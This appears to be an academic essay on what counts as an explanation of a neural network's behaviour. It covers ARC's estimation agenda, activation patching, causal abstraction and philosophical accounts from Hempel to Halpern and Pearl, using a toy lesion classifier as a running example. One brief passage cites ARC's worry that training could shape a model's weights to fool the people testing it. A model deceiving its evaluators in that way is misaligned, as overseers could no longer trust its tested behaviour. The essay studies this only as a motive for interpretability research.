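ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a suitable explanation always exists. Roughly, every network design would have a mechanistic estimator, and for any setting of the weights, some explanation about as long as the weights would make that estimator at least as accurate as sampling in the same amount of time. To stop the explanation from merely stating the answer, ARC requires the estimator to reach this accuracy on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network. The explanation can be as incomprehensible to people as the weights are.

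Some facts about a network would still have no explanation beyond a calculation. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 for 49% of its inputs, where a rough argument predicts 50%. The gap may come from gates that share inputs, which an explanation can include. But if only the first 10 bits affect the output, there are just 1,024 cases, and getting 1 in about 49% of them is no more surprising than getting 502 heads in 1,024 coin tosses. The explanation should then include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter and leave the estimator to check the 1,024 cases, because nothing else explains why the figure is 49% and not 50%.

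The principle isn't yet a precise conjecture, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". ARC's working rule is that an estimator must never assume that unobserved behaviour, of the whole model or any part of it, resembles observed behaviour. The estimator may still choose at random which parts to examine closely, provided it doesn't treat those parts as typical of the rest.

Even for random networks the problem isn't solved. ARC admits that its methods break down as networks get deeper, and in 2026 it opened a public contest to find better ones, with any method allowed. The networks in the first round were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that ran every network on the same fixed set of carefully spaced inputs and scored 4.2 times better than the random sampling used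 for comparison. ARC had strongly expected the best methods to avoid running the network on examples. One entry doesn't refute that, but it shows how much someone can improve on random sampling without first looking for structure in the weights. The second round used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, with a deadline of 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

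### Why "Obama" follows "Barack"

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, became sceptical that its wider plans could succeed. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025) asks why the language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama". The full explanation includes an American election and its causes, none of which is in the network. For anyone studying GPT-2, the pairing is just a regularity in the training text. But once we accept some regularities without explanation, we need a reason not to accept "the model behaves well whenever we test it" in the same way. That is the sort of fact ARC most wants to explain.

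Matolcsi also worries that explanations could go beyond what the model has learned. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the moon orbits the earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would seem better by most standards, so a program searching for good explanations could spend all its time rediscovering physics the model never learned, and never reach the facts that matter for safety.

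An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system, and accepts unexplained regularities only in data that come from outside the system. If losing the queen makes a chess program 96% less likely to beat a particular opponent, ARC thinks this should be derivable from the two programs. A single explanation should cover all the structure in a model, while the estimator works out the unstructured details as it gets more computing time. ARC therefore doesn't need to decide in advance which of the model's behaviours deserve an explanation. The researcher concedes that ARC still faces a similar choice about which facts to learn from the data.

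For the lesion classifier, this means that we may use samples to learn how often a clinic's photographs show rulers, but should derive the classifier's response to rulers from its weights. ARC justifies this difference by arguing that training has shaped the weights to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, while nothing has shaped the outside world in that way. This is a sensible reason to distrust tests of a model, but it doesn't show that the derivation is feasible. ARC has not yet done anything like it for a trained network as large as the classifier, and Matolcsi recalls that ARC's researchers usually gave their most ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success.

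Cryptography raises a further difficulty. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn anything from its code except which inputs produce which outputs. ARC accepts that analysing a finished network would be hopeless if its weights had been scrambled this way. It proposes instead to watch the training and record each structure as it forms. Someone who had watched could then have an explanation that nobody could recover from the weights alone, though it would be equally correct for everyone.

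### What remains relative

An estimator may give a different estimate if it has more arguments or more time. This doesn't make the explanation relative to knowledge in Hempel's sense, because the arguments are part of the explanans and the time limit can be stated explicitly. Two people who use the same estimator with the same arguments and time limit get the same estimate, even if one of them already knows the true answer.

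The reference class, or prior, is harder to dismiss, because "treat the rest as random" means nothing until we say what the random alternatives are. A natural candidate is the distribution from which developers draw the starting weights. Wu and colleagues used a standard one, which doesn't depend on anyone's expectations. But training moves the weights away from anything typical of that distribution, so almost every trained network is extraordinarily surprising compared with random starting weights.

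ARC suggests looking for a more structured distribution, under which the trained weights would look like a typical random sample. It doubts that this works exactly as stated, since a model might begin by transforming its weights in a way that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and the useful structure would then be in the transformed weights. Another difficulty is that many distributions would fit the same set of weights. The obvious choice is the one with the shortest description, but the length of a description, like that of a proof, depends on the language it is written in.

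Translating between two general-purpose programming languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, however long the description is. That number may be negligible for a network with a trillion parameters, but it could easily determine which explanation ranks best for a circuit whose best explanation takes 23 bits.

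## Explaining by the mechanism inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out how a network arrives at its outputs. In the lesion classifier, they might look for neurons that respond to ink and trace how those neurons raise the score. This kind of explanation doesn't seem to need a reference class or a prior, because whether the neurons raise the score doesn't depend on what anyone knows about them.

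### The ontic and epistemic conceptions

Papers by Coffa and Mellor in the 1970s convinced Salmon that philosophers needed to separate three conceptions of explanation. On the epistemic conception, in its classic form, an explanation is an argument showing that an event was to be expected. On the modal conception, it shows that the event had to happen. On the ontic conception, it shows how the event fits into the patterns of the world, which are usually causal.

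Salmon argues in *Scientific Explanation* that the three conceptions hardly seem to differ if the world is deterministic. An astronomer who deduces an eclipse from the earlier positions of the sun, earth and moon shows that it was to be expected and had to happen, and also shows what caused it. The conceptions differ for chance events. A radon atom's decay in a particular minute was neither necessary nor to be expected, but we can still say what physical process it came from.

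The conceptions also differ for the lesion classifier, although it is deterministic. If an exact copy of the classifier flags an image, the original is certain to flag it too. But on the ontic conception, the copy's answer doesn't explain the original's flag, because the copy has no part in producing it.

*Ontic or epistemic conception of explanation* traces the ontic conception to Coffa, who had no interest in mechanisms, and credits Salmon with turning it into an account of causal mechanisms. Craver, in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, opposes the many views on which we explain something by bringing it under a general representation, such as a model or a schema. For Craver, the mechanism itself can be the explanation, even if nobody has described it. Povich (2017), in *Model and World*, defends a version on which models explain, but only if they give roughly true information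 about what the explanandum depends on. On both versions, the nurse cannot lose an explanation by learning about the flash.

Other philosophers, such as William Bechtel, reply that a mechanism merely operates, and that people explain by using descriptions of it. This is partly a dispute about words. Even if explaining requires a person, it doesn't follow that the person's knowledge determines which mechanism produced the flag.

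### Causes as things that would change the outcome

The ontic conception needs an account of what causes are. Many interpretability researchers use the philosopher James Woodward's, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) also adopt in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. On this account, we explain an outcome by identifying what would have made a difference to it, so that we can say what would have happened if things had been different.

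The differences have to come from interventions. An intervention sets one thing directly, overriding whatever normally controls it, and lets everything else run as usual. If we push a barometer's needle down by hand, no storm follows, so the reading doesn't cause storms. Lengthening a flagpole lengthens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow by tilting the ground doesn't change the pole's height. Interventions therefore give the asymmetry that the D-N model lacked.

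Woodward requires only that an intervention be possible in principle. Some statisticians have wanted it to be one that people can actually carry out, which would make what counts as a cause depend on the available tools. The difference hardly matters for a network, because anyone with the network's file can set any activation to any value. Woodward's definition also includes no condition about what anyone knows, although some other causal definitions of explanation do.

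### Activation patching

Researchers often intervene on a network by running it on one input while replacing some activations with the values they had on another input. This is called activation patching, or an interchange intervention.

Suppose a toy lesion classifier has three neurons between its input and its score. As before, each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent:

- Neuron A has activation 4 × ink.
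- Neuron B has activation 2 × border + 2 × colour.
- Neuron C has activation 1 × ink, but the connection from C to the score has a weight of 0.

The score is A + B − 3, and the classifier flags the lesion if the score is 0 or more. One photograph has ink and nothing else, so A is 4, B is 0, C is 1 and the score is 1. Another has only an irregular border, so A is 0, B is 2, C is 0 and the score is −1. We now run the classifier on the inked photograph and copy in one activation at a time from the other:

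| Activation copied | Score of the inked photograph | Flag? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Yes |
| A (0 instead of 4) | −3 | No |
| B (2 instead of 0) | 3 | Yes |
| C (0 instead of 1) | 1 | Yes |

A caused the difference. Patching shows that C has no effect, even though a probe could read the presence of ink from C just as accurately as from A.

Patching can also miss causes. If a photograph has ink, an irregular border and uneven colour, neurons A and B are both 4 and the score is 5. Setting either one to 0 leaves a score of 1, so the flag stays. Setting both to 0 removes the flag, but someone who patched only one neuron at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

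The result also depends on the other photograph. If it had ink too, copying A would change nothing. A patch explains why the classifier flagged this photograph but not the other one, so comparing it with a different photograph changes what is being explained.

### The explanation a network already contains

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out what such research is looking for. They count an explanation of a network as mechanistic only if it meets four requirements:

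| Requirement | What it means | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It concerns the network, not the software around it | "The chatbot was right because it used a calculator" |
| Ontic | It refers to real things | "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" |
| Causal-mechanistic | It gives a chain of causes without gaps | "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" |
| Falsifiable | Tests could show it to be wrong | An account that would fit any activations at all |

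They argue that a network that does well on new cases already contains an explanation of its behaviour, which they call the "ur-explanation", from a German prefix meaning "original". It is the idealised explanation of the network's behaviour on some range of inputs, in terms of the structures the network learned. Researchers try to extract it, and a good explanation matches it.

This lets them distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful, over a range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives for each layer match the network's. Suppose one program adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, and another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both output 5,050, but only the first goes through the running totals 1, 3, 6 and so on. A description of the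 second program would therefore be behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful to the first.

This definition does not refer to what anyone knows. It is easy to satisfy, because a complete replay of the network gives every activation exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that such a replay is always available and that it proves the network gives this output for this input. They call it the "straightforward explanation" and say it is usually not a good one, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

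The definition may be too strict in another way, because an explanation could describe the steps correctly and still not match the network layer by layer. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that the number of layers is a design choice, and that the same computation can often fit into fewer layers or spread over more.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that the ur-explanation is unique. They adapt an argument that philosophers use to defend belief in electrons and other unobservable things, which is that the success of our scientific theories would be a miracle if they were far from the truth. Similarly, they argue, a network could hardly predict so well without having captured some real structure, and an explanation could hardly predict the activations at every layer without being close to the ur-explanation. This gives a reason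 to think that there is structure to find, but it doesn't show that only one description fits that structure, since two explanations that predict the activations equally well would get equal support.

### Whether the best explanation can be relative

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also write that the best explanation is "interpreter-relative". It depends on the interpreters' starting concepts and assumptions, which kinds of explanation they find easy to follow, and what they want to do. Someone who only wants to steer a model roughly may need less precision than someone who has to guarantee that it is safe.

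Their example is the sparse autoencoder. Anyone who uses one assumes that few features are active at once and that the network's activations are sums of those features, though the method may look free of human assumptions because nobody specifies the features in advance.

This is mostly compatible with the explanation already being in the network. Several accurate explanations of the same network may exist, and people with different aims may prefer different ones. An engineer may want to know every neuron that affects the score, while a hospital may want to know only that ink raises it. Both accounts can be true, regardless of who reads them.

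The difficulty is the word "idealised" in the definition of the ur-explanation. If the ideal is complete accuracy, the ur-explanation is just the full trace, which they consider a poor explanation. If the ideal is the best explanation, the ur-explanation depends on the interpreter, so the network can't contain a single one for everybody.

They could avoid both results by using their own definition of structure. They say that a system has structure if describing how it produces its behaviour takes fewer bits than describing the behaviour itself. The ur-explanation could then be the shortest description that reaches a stated degree of accuracy. It would depend on that degree and on the language of the description, but not on anyone's beliefs. Experiments can help to determine whether there is only one such description.

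### When an algorithm describes a network

We usually explain a network's behaviour in terms of things like ink or borders, but the network contains only numbers, so we need a way to translate between them. Causal abstraction is a theory of when the translation is correct. It treats both the network and the algorithm proposed to explain it as causal models, in which each variable is a function of others and we can intervene on any of them.

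The standard example is a puzzle about pairs. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both contain matching objects or neither does. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

1. Check whether the first pair matches.
2. Check whether the second pair matches.
3. Answer yes if the two results are the same.

Here is a simplified version of a network that Geiger and colleagues use. Its inputs *x*₁ to *x*₄ are each 0 or 1, and every neuron turns negative sums into zero:

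```
h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)        h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
h3 = max(0, x3 − x4)        h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)
k1 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)
k2 = max(0, h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
y  = k1 + k2                (0 means yes, 1 means no)
```

If the first pair matches, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both 0. Otherwise one of them is 1. We can therefore translate "*h*₁ equals *h*₂" as "the first pair matches", and do the same for *h*₃, *h*₄ and the second pair.

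We can test the translation on the input 1, 0, 1, 1. The first pair differs and the second matches, so the network gives *y* = 1, which means "no". If we replace *h*₁ and *h*₂ with their values from an input whose first pair matches, all four *h* values are 0, so *y* becomes 0, which means "yes". The algorithm's answer also changes to "yes" if we set the result of its first step to "matches".

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if this works for every permitted intervention:

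```
translate(run the network with an intervention)
    = run the algorithm with the translated intervention
```

Researchers measure how closely a network meets this condition by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and other researchers trained a network on the same puzzle and could not match the algorithm's variables to separate groups of neurons. They succeeded after rotating the space of activations, which means describing it with combinations of neurons' activations. For example, two activations *u* and *v* might become *u* + *v* and *u* − *v*, apart from a scaling factor. A researcher can then change *u* + *v*, keep *u* − *v* fixed and convert the result back into activations.

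Whether a network implements an algorithm therefore depends on which translations we permit. Geiger and colleagues make this explicit in their definition, which is relative to a class of translations, such as rotations or all reversible functions.

### Thousands of mechanisms in one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards pick out a single mechanism. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list and check the candidate explanations.

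They tried both of the usual strategies. One starts by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right outputs when everything else is deleted. They found 85 circuits that made no errors. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, so that each gate's value followed from the ones before it. They found an average of 535.8 such labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

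The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Many algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, while another checks whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

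As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. These are undercounts, because a full search would have taken too long. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates.

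They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and method of simplification but propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places. This definition seems too broad. A circuit passes if it gives the right outputs on its own, and several parts of a network can do that. In an earlier example, ink alone was enough to guarantee the toy classifier's flag, and so were an irregular border and uneven colour together. Those facts don't conflict, and neither do 85 claims that different parts of the network are each enough to produce the right outputs.

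Some of the different labels may be compatible too. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two inputs, each 0 or 1. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we set the threshold at 1.5. Both descriptions are correct. They conflict only if someone also claims that the rest of the network responds when the activation changes from 0 to 1 but not from 1 to 2, or the reverse, which we can test by making both changes.

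Some of the explanations will turn out to be incompatible. But we can't tell from the number of explanations alone how many conflict and how many are true descriptions of a network with redundant parts.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task if we permit every reversible translation. The possible inputs must be countable, and the network must be large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit in order. Every layer must also keep different inputs distinct, and changing that layer's activations must be enough to produce any output.

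The proof works because each input produces its own pattern of activations. Since the pattern identifies the input, a flexible enough translation can map it to the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. When we intervene on a variable, the translation can set the activations to whatever values make the remaining layers give the algorithm's answer. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem in philosophy, arguing that almost any physical object runs almost any program if the definition of running a program is loose enough.

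Sutter and colleagues tested whether such translations could be found in practice by using small neural networks as translators. On the puzzle about pairs, rotations matched the algorithm well in the early layers of a trained network but much less well in the third. With these more flexible translators, the difference disappeared. They even reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights. They failed on one algorithm, which begins by copying the first object. Accuracy there stayed around 50%, probably because the translators were still too small.

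They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the one that isn't the giver. Flexible translators matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size before any training, when the models couldn't do the task at all. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. The most flexible translator was nearly perfect on it from the start, while the accuracy of rotations rose roughly as the model learned.

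An untrained model doesn't complete these sentences, so an explanation of how it completes them can't be right. The translator must be supplying the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also trained a translator on one set of names and tested it on others, and its accuracy was low. It had apparently learned how to get the right answers for particular names without finding anything in the model that worked for names in general.

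Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a milder conclusion. They think that even an odd translation describes real ways to control the network, so the network does implement the algorithm in a minimal sense. Their example is a two-gate circuit for the puzzle. One gate checks whether the first pair matches, and the other computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No gate checks the second pair, but that pair matches exactly when the two gates agree, so we can treat their agreement as a variable. To set this variable for every input, we must rewire a gate, not just change its value.

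It would be odd to explain this circuit's success by saying that it checks each pair and compares the results. Geiger and colleagues agree that such a claim can be true without explaining much. They suggest that a good explanation should predict what the system will do in new cases. If a child solves the puzzle for shapes and faces by checking each pair, we should expect the child to solve it for arrows too, once they can tell up from down.

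This is a sensible standard, and Sutter and colleagues' test with new names is an example of it. Whether a translation works for new names depends on the translation and the network. People's interests affect which new cases they decide matter.

### Comparing mechanisms and choosing the shortest

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Two descriptions that differ only in wording would then count as the same interpretation.

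They also propose a way to compare two networks without interpreting either. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect how it does the task. Then they check whether each network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network, after allowing for rotations and other linear changes. The score is close to 1 if the networks resemble each other as much as they resemble their own variants, and close to 0 if they always resemble their own variants more.

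They tried this on networks that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of the numbers 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the numbers and two that count them, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms. In a test on sentences like the one about Juana, pairs of models averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between families. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

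The method looks promising for sorting networks into groups, but it doesn't establish which interpretation of a given network is right. To make variants of a language model, researchers first have to find a circuit, and the model may have many circuits. The comparison also allows only linear changes, so using it means assuming an answer to the question that Sutter and colleagues raised. Sun and Toneva themselves say that an interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction, and that trying to avoid choosing a level gives absurd results about which algorithms are equivalent.

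Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing the most concise explanation among those that are faithful enough. They require an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct what each part of the network does, within a stated margin of error. They then measure its length as the sum of two costs:

```
cost of describing the parts and how they connect
    + cost of relating the parts to the interpreter's concepts
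```

They call the first bit count objective, because it depends only on the model, and the second subjective. Rewriting a network in simpler parts improves the explanation if it removes at least as many bits from the first count as it adds to the second.

Suppose a rewriting shortens the description of the classifier's parts from 1,000 bits to 600, but the new parts are less familiar. Relating them to known concepts takes an engineer 300 bits, up from 100 for the old parts, so the total falls from 1,100 to 900 and the explanation is better. It takes a dermatologist 700 bits, also up from 100, so the total rises to 1,300 and the explanation is worse.

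Even the objective cost requires a code, which sets how many bits each kind of part takes. Gauderis and colleagues recommend a code that gives shorter descriptions to the kinds of parts people are likely to understand. This should keep the two costs from conflicting, but it also puts an assumption about people into the cost that was supposed to depend only on the model.

### Does the explainer have to choose?

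These results suggest an argument for epistemic relativity. Many mechanisms fit the same network equally well, so the facts don't determine which one explains its behaviour. The explainer has to choose one, so the explanation depends on the explainer.

Hempel faced a similar situation when two arguments with true premises supported opposite conclusions, and he introduced *K* to choose between them. But the argument about mechanisms is weaker, because the competing mechanisms all lead to the output that occurred. It also conflates three different situations.

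Sometimes two explanations that cite different mechanisms are both true, as when two parts of a network could each produce the output alone.

Sometimes the researchers' tests are too weak to distinguish between competing explanations. The XOR network had only four basic inputs, and a circuit passed if its outputs were right. Further interventions might eliminate many of the candidates. If they do, some candidates already described the network better than others before anyone ran those tests.

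There may also be true ties, which no intervention could break. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, where physicists can use either Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's and get the same predictions. But a tie doesn't make either explanation relative to a person, because choosing one doesn't make it better than the other.

The results do show that, besides the network and its output, we have to specify which inputs we mean, which variables and translations we permit, and how much error we accept. If two researchers agree on all of these but disagree about whether the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, one of them is wrong, even if they know different things about the network. If they learn more, they may prefer other variables, but the first result remains true. By contrast, the nurse asked the same question about the same photograph throughout, and on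 Hempel's account a new fact was enough to make the explanation no longer count as one.

A network can implement an algorithm relative to a rotated basis for its activations but not relative to single neurons. Both facts are true for everyone, so choosing the variables is like choosing which question to ask.

It is harder to say whether some variables are the right ones. Sutter and colleagues think their results for rotations make linear translations more plausible, but admit that they can't justify this intuition formally. One possible reason for this intuition is that a layer usually begins by computing weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can pick up a linear variable in one step. It might need several more layers to recover what a flexible translator finds. This reason concerns the network rather than the researchers, but it is not conclusive, since there is good evidence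 that some small networks store information in ways that no rotation reveals.

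## Definitions of explanation that include what the questioner knows

Hempel made statistical explanation relative to *K* because true premises could support opposite conclusions. Bas van Fraassen, Peter Gärdenfors, and Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl included the questioner in their definitions because people usually explain things to a particular person, who already knows some facts and wants to know others.

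### What a why-question asks

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. Three things determine which question someone is asking:

- The topic is the fact that the question is about.
- The contrast class is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why he ate the apple and not some other fruit, or why he ate it and didn't give it back to Eve.
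- The relevance relation settles what kind of fact would count as an answer. We can explain why blood circulates by saying that the heart pumps it, or that it brings oxygen to the tissues.

"Why did the classifier flag this photograph?" can therefore express several questions:

| Alternative to the topic | Kind of fact wanted | An answer |
|---|---|---|
| It flagged the photograph of the mole beside it | What the photographs show | Only this one shows ink |
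| It passed this photograph | How training went | Inked lesions in the training images were malignant more often |
| It passed this photograph | What flags are for | A flag gets a doctor to look at the lesion |

An answer has the form "the topic, in contrast to the alternatives, because *A*". It is true if the topic and *A* are true, the alternatives are false, and *A* is relevant in the way the question requires.

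Contrast classes help with the earlier case of paresis. If a mother asks why one of her sons developed it and his brothers didn't, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But his syphilis doesn't explain why he developed paresis and the other members of his country club didn't, if they all had untreated syphilis too.

Van Fraassen also uses a body *K* of accepted theory and information. A why-question arises only if *K* implies that the topic is true and the alternatives are false. We use *K* to judge how probable an answer is, how far it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether a better answer makes it irrelevant. When we judge how far an answer favours the topic, we have to set aside our knowledge that the topic is true, since otherwise the topic's probability is already 1. Van Fraassen therefore uses only part of *K* for this judgement, but admits that he can't say much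 about how to select that part.

An answer can favour the topic even if it lowers the topic's probability. Suppose a network sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and we ask why it chose "husky". At first, "husky" and nine other categories each have a probability of .099, and the other 990 share the remaining .01. We then get an answer that lowers "husky" to .09 and spreads the other .91 evenly over the 999 alternatives. "Husky" was tied with nine other categories, and is now about 100 times as probable as any alternative.

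### Whether any fact can explain any other

In 1987 Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen puts no limits on the relevance relation. Someone could ask why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and count only the influence of the stars as relevant. Kitcher and Salmon concluded that, for any two true statements, there is a context in which the first is the only explanation of the second.

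This can easily happen with the lesion classifier. Suppose the clinic's street number is even, and a nurse counts only facts about street numbers as relevant to the flag. "Because the clinic's street number is even" is then a true answer. It can even get the highest possible rating for favouring the flag. The part of *K* we use to judge it might include "the street number is odd or the classifier flags this photograph", which is true because the classifier did flag it. That sentence doesn't imply the flag by itself, but it does when combined with the answer.

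Van Fraassen has a reply, since he also writes that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Context then only selects among factors that accepted science already recognises, which excludes street numbers and the stars. *The Pragmatics of explanation* (Cani, 2016) likewise argues that Kitcher and Salmon misunderstood the role of context. However, van Fraassen's formal definition doesn't include this limit, and elsewhere he allows even witches' spells to count as relevant and rejects them only later, when judging answers. The reply succeeds only if the limit is part of the definition. For a classifier, the limit could be that a factor is relevant to a flag only if intervening on it could change the score.

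Van Fraassen might find this too strict, because he thinks even the direction of an explanation can depend on context. In a story he tells, a man builds a tower just high enough for its shadow to cover, at every sunset, the terrace where he first declared his love. The length of the shadow then seems to explain the height of the tower, whereas a flagpole's height usually explains the length of its shadow. Similarly, someone might edit a photograph until a classifier flags it, and explain a dark pixel by saying that it was needed for the flag. But in both cases the person's plan came first and explains the result, so neither case shows that an effect can explain its cause.

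### Raising the probability of something already known

Gärdenfors (1980), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations*, proposed that an explanation must increase the "belief value" of the explanandum (the fact being explained) relative to a given knowledge situation. Chajewska and Halpern (1997), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, set out a later version of this account, which represents a person's beliefs as probabilities.

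A nurse who asks why the classifier flagged a photograph already knows that it did. The flag has a probability of 1 for the nurse, and nothing can raise it further. Gärdenfors's solution is to go back to a belief state in which the nurse doesn't yet accept the flag but keeps as many other beliefs as possible. This is called contraction. If *P* stands for the nurse's present probabilities and *P*⁻ for the contracted ones, *X* explains *E* when:

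```
P⁻(E given X) > P⁻(E)     and     P(X) < 1
```

The second condition requires that the nurse not already know *X*. Suppose that, before seeing the result, the nurse thought that 20% of photographs show ink, and that the classifier flags 90% of those and 15% of the others. The probability of a flag was .2 × .9 + .8 × .15 = .30 overall, and .90 given ink. Ink therefore explains the flag for this nurse, provided the nurse hasn't yet seen the ink.

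In Gärdenfors's example, Mr Johansson gets lung cancer after years of working with asbestos. A friend who knows about his job but not the risk needs to hear that 70% of people who work with asbestos develop lung cancer. Someone who knows the risk but not his job needs to hear that he worked with asbestos, and someone who knows neither needs to hear both.

It isn't always clear which beliefs to remove in a contraction. Suppose the classifier also sent the nurse an automatic email about the flag. A nurse who forgets the flag but remembers the email will still be nearly certain that there was a flag, so the ink will explain almost nothing. The belief about the email must also be removed, but the definition doesn't specify which beliefs to remove along with the flag. Van Fraassen has the same problem when selecting part of *K*.

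Chajewska and Halpern raise two further difficulties. The statement "The classifier flagged the photograph and a coin landed heads" raises the probability of the flag to 1, so it counts as the best possible explanation for anyone who hasn't seen the coin. A symptom can also count as an explanation of the disease that causes it, because learning of the symptom makes the disease more probable. Gärdenfors accepts this as an explanation, though not a causal one. Chajewska and Halpern reply that a symptom explains why a doctor believes the patient has the disease, but not why the patient has it.

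Similarly, if an exact copy of the classifier flags an input, that explains why we expected the original to flag it, but not why the original did. Páez (2009), in *Artificial Explanations*, goes further and argues that Gärdenfors's account conflicts with both how philosophers have understood explanation and how scientists explain things.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Halpern and Pearl (*Causes and Explanations*, 2005) avoid these results by defining explanation in terms of causes. They describe a situation with a set of variables and equations that determine each variable's value from the values of others. The context is the set of values that come from outside the model. Together, the equations and the context determine what happens and what would happen under any intervention.

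Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and shatters it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it instead. Halpern's later definition of a cause still counts Suzy's throw as one, because it lets us hold some other facts fixed at their actual values. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the intact bottle, and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. We can't do the same for Billy's throw, because Suzy's rock did hit the bottle. The definition also requires that a cause have no superfluous parts.

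So far nothing refers to what anyone knows. Explanation does, because Halpern and Pearl define it relative to the contexts that the person asking considers possible. They also call this set *K*, though unlike Hempel's *K* it contains possible situations instead of sentences. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, give the current conditions for *X* to explain an outcome:

| Condition | What it requires |
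|---|---|
| Cause | In every context in *K* where *X* and the outcome both occur, at least one part of *X* is a cause of the outcome or part of one |
| Sufficiency | In every context in *K*, an intervention that brings about *X* results in the outcome |
| Minimality | No smaller part of *X* meets the first two conditions |
| Compatibility | *X* and the outcome occur together in some context in *K* |
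| Novelty | The outcome occurs without *X* in some context in *K* |

Only a nontrivial explanation has to meet the last condition. In the original version, every explanation had to meet it, and the outcome had to occur in every context in *K*.

Halpern and Pass apply the definition to the bottle under three states of knowledge:

| What the person asking considers possible | What explains the shattering |
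|---|---|
| Both threw and Suzy's rock hit first; both threw and Billy's hit first; or only Suzy threw | Suzy and Billy both threw |
| Both threw, and either rock may have hit first | The same, but trivially |
| Neither threw, only one threw, or both threw and the rocks hit together | Suzy threw; or, as a separate explanation, Billy threw |

In the first row, either throw would be enough to shatter the bottle, but neither meets the cause condition alone, because the other rock may have hit first. The two throws together meet it, because if both people threw, at least one of the throws must have been a cause. In the second row, the person already knows that both threw. In the third, if both rocks hit together, neither throw is a cause by itself, but each is part of a cause, which is enough to meet the condition. Citing both throws would therefore violate minimality.

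These conditions are strict, so Halpern and Pearl also allow partial explanations. If Victoria has a tan, we might explain it by saying she took a holiday in the Canary Islands, though it may have been cloudy there and she may have used a tanning salon. If the probability that it was sunny is 0.9, the holiday is a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9.

The choice of variables can also create explanations. A television may sometimes have no picture for reasons nobody understands. Those reasons can't be part of an explanation if they belong to the context, but they can if we name them and make them a variable in the model. Halpern and Pearl compare this with explaining events by gods, and with medicine's practice of naming clusters of symptoms.

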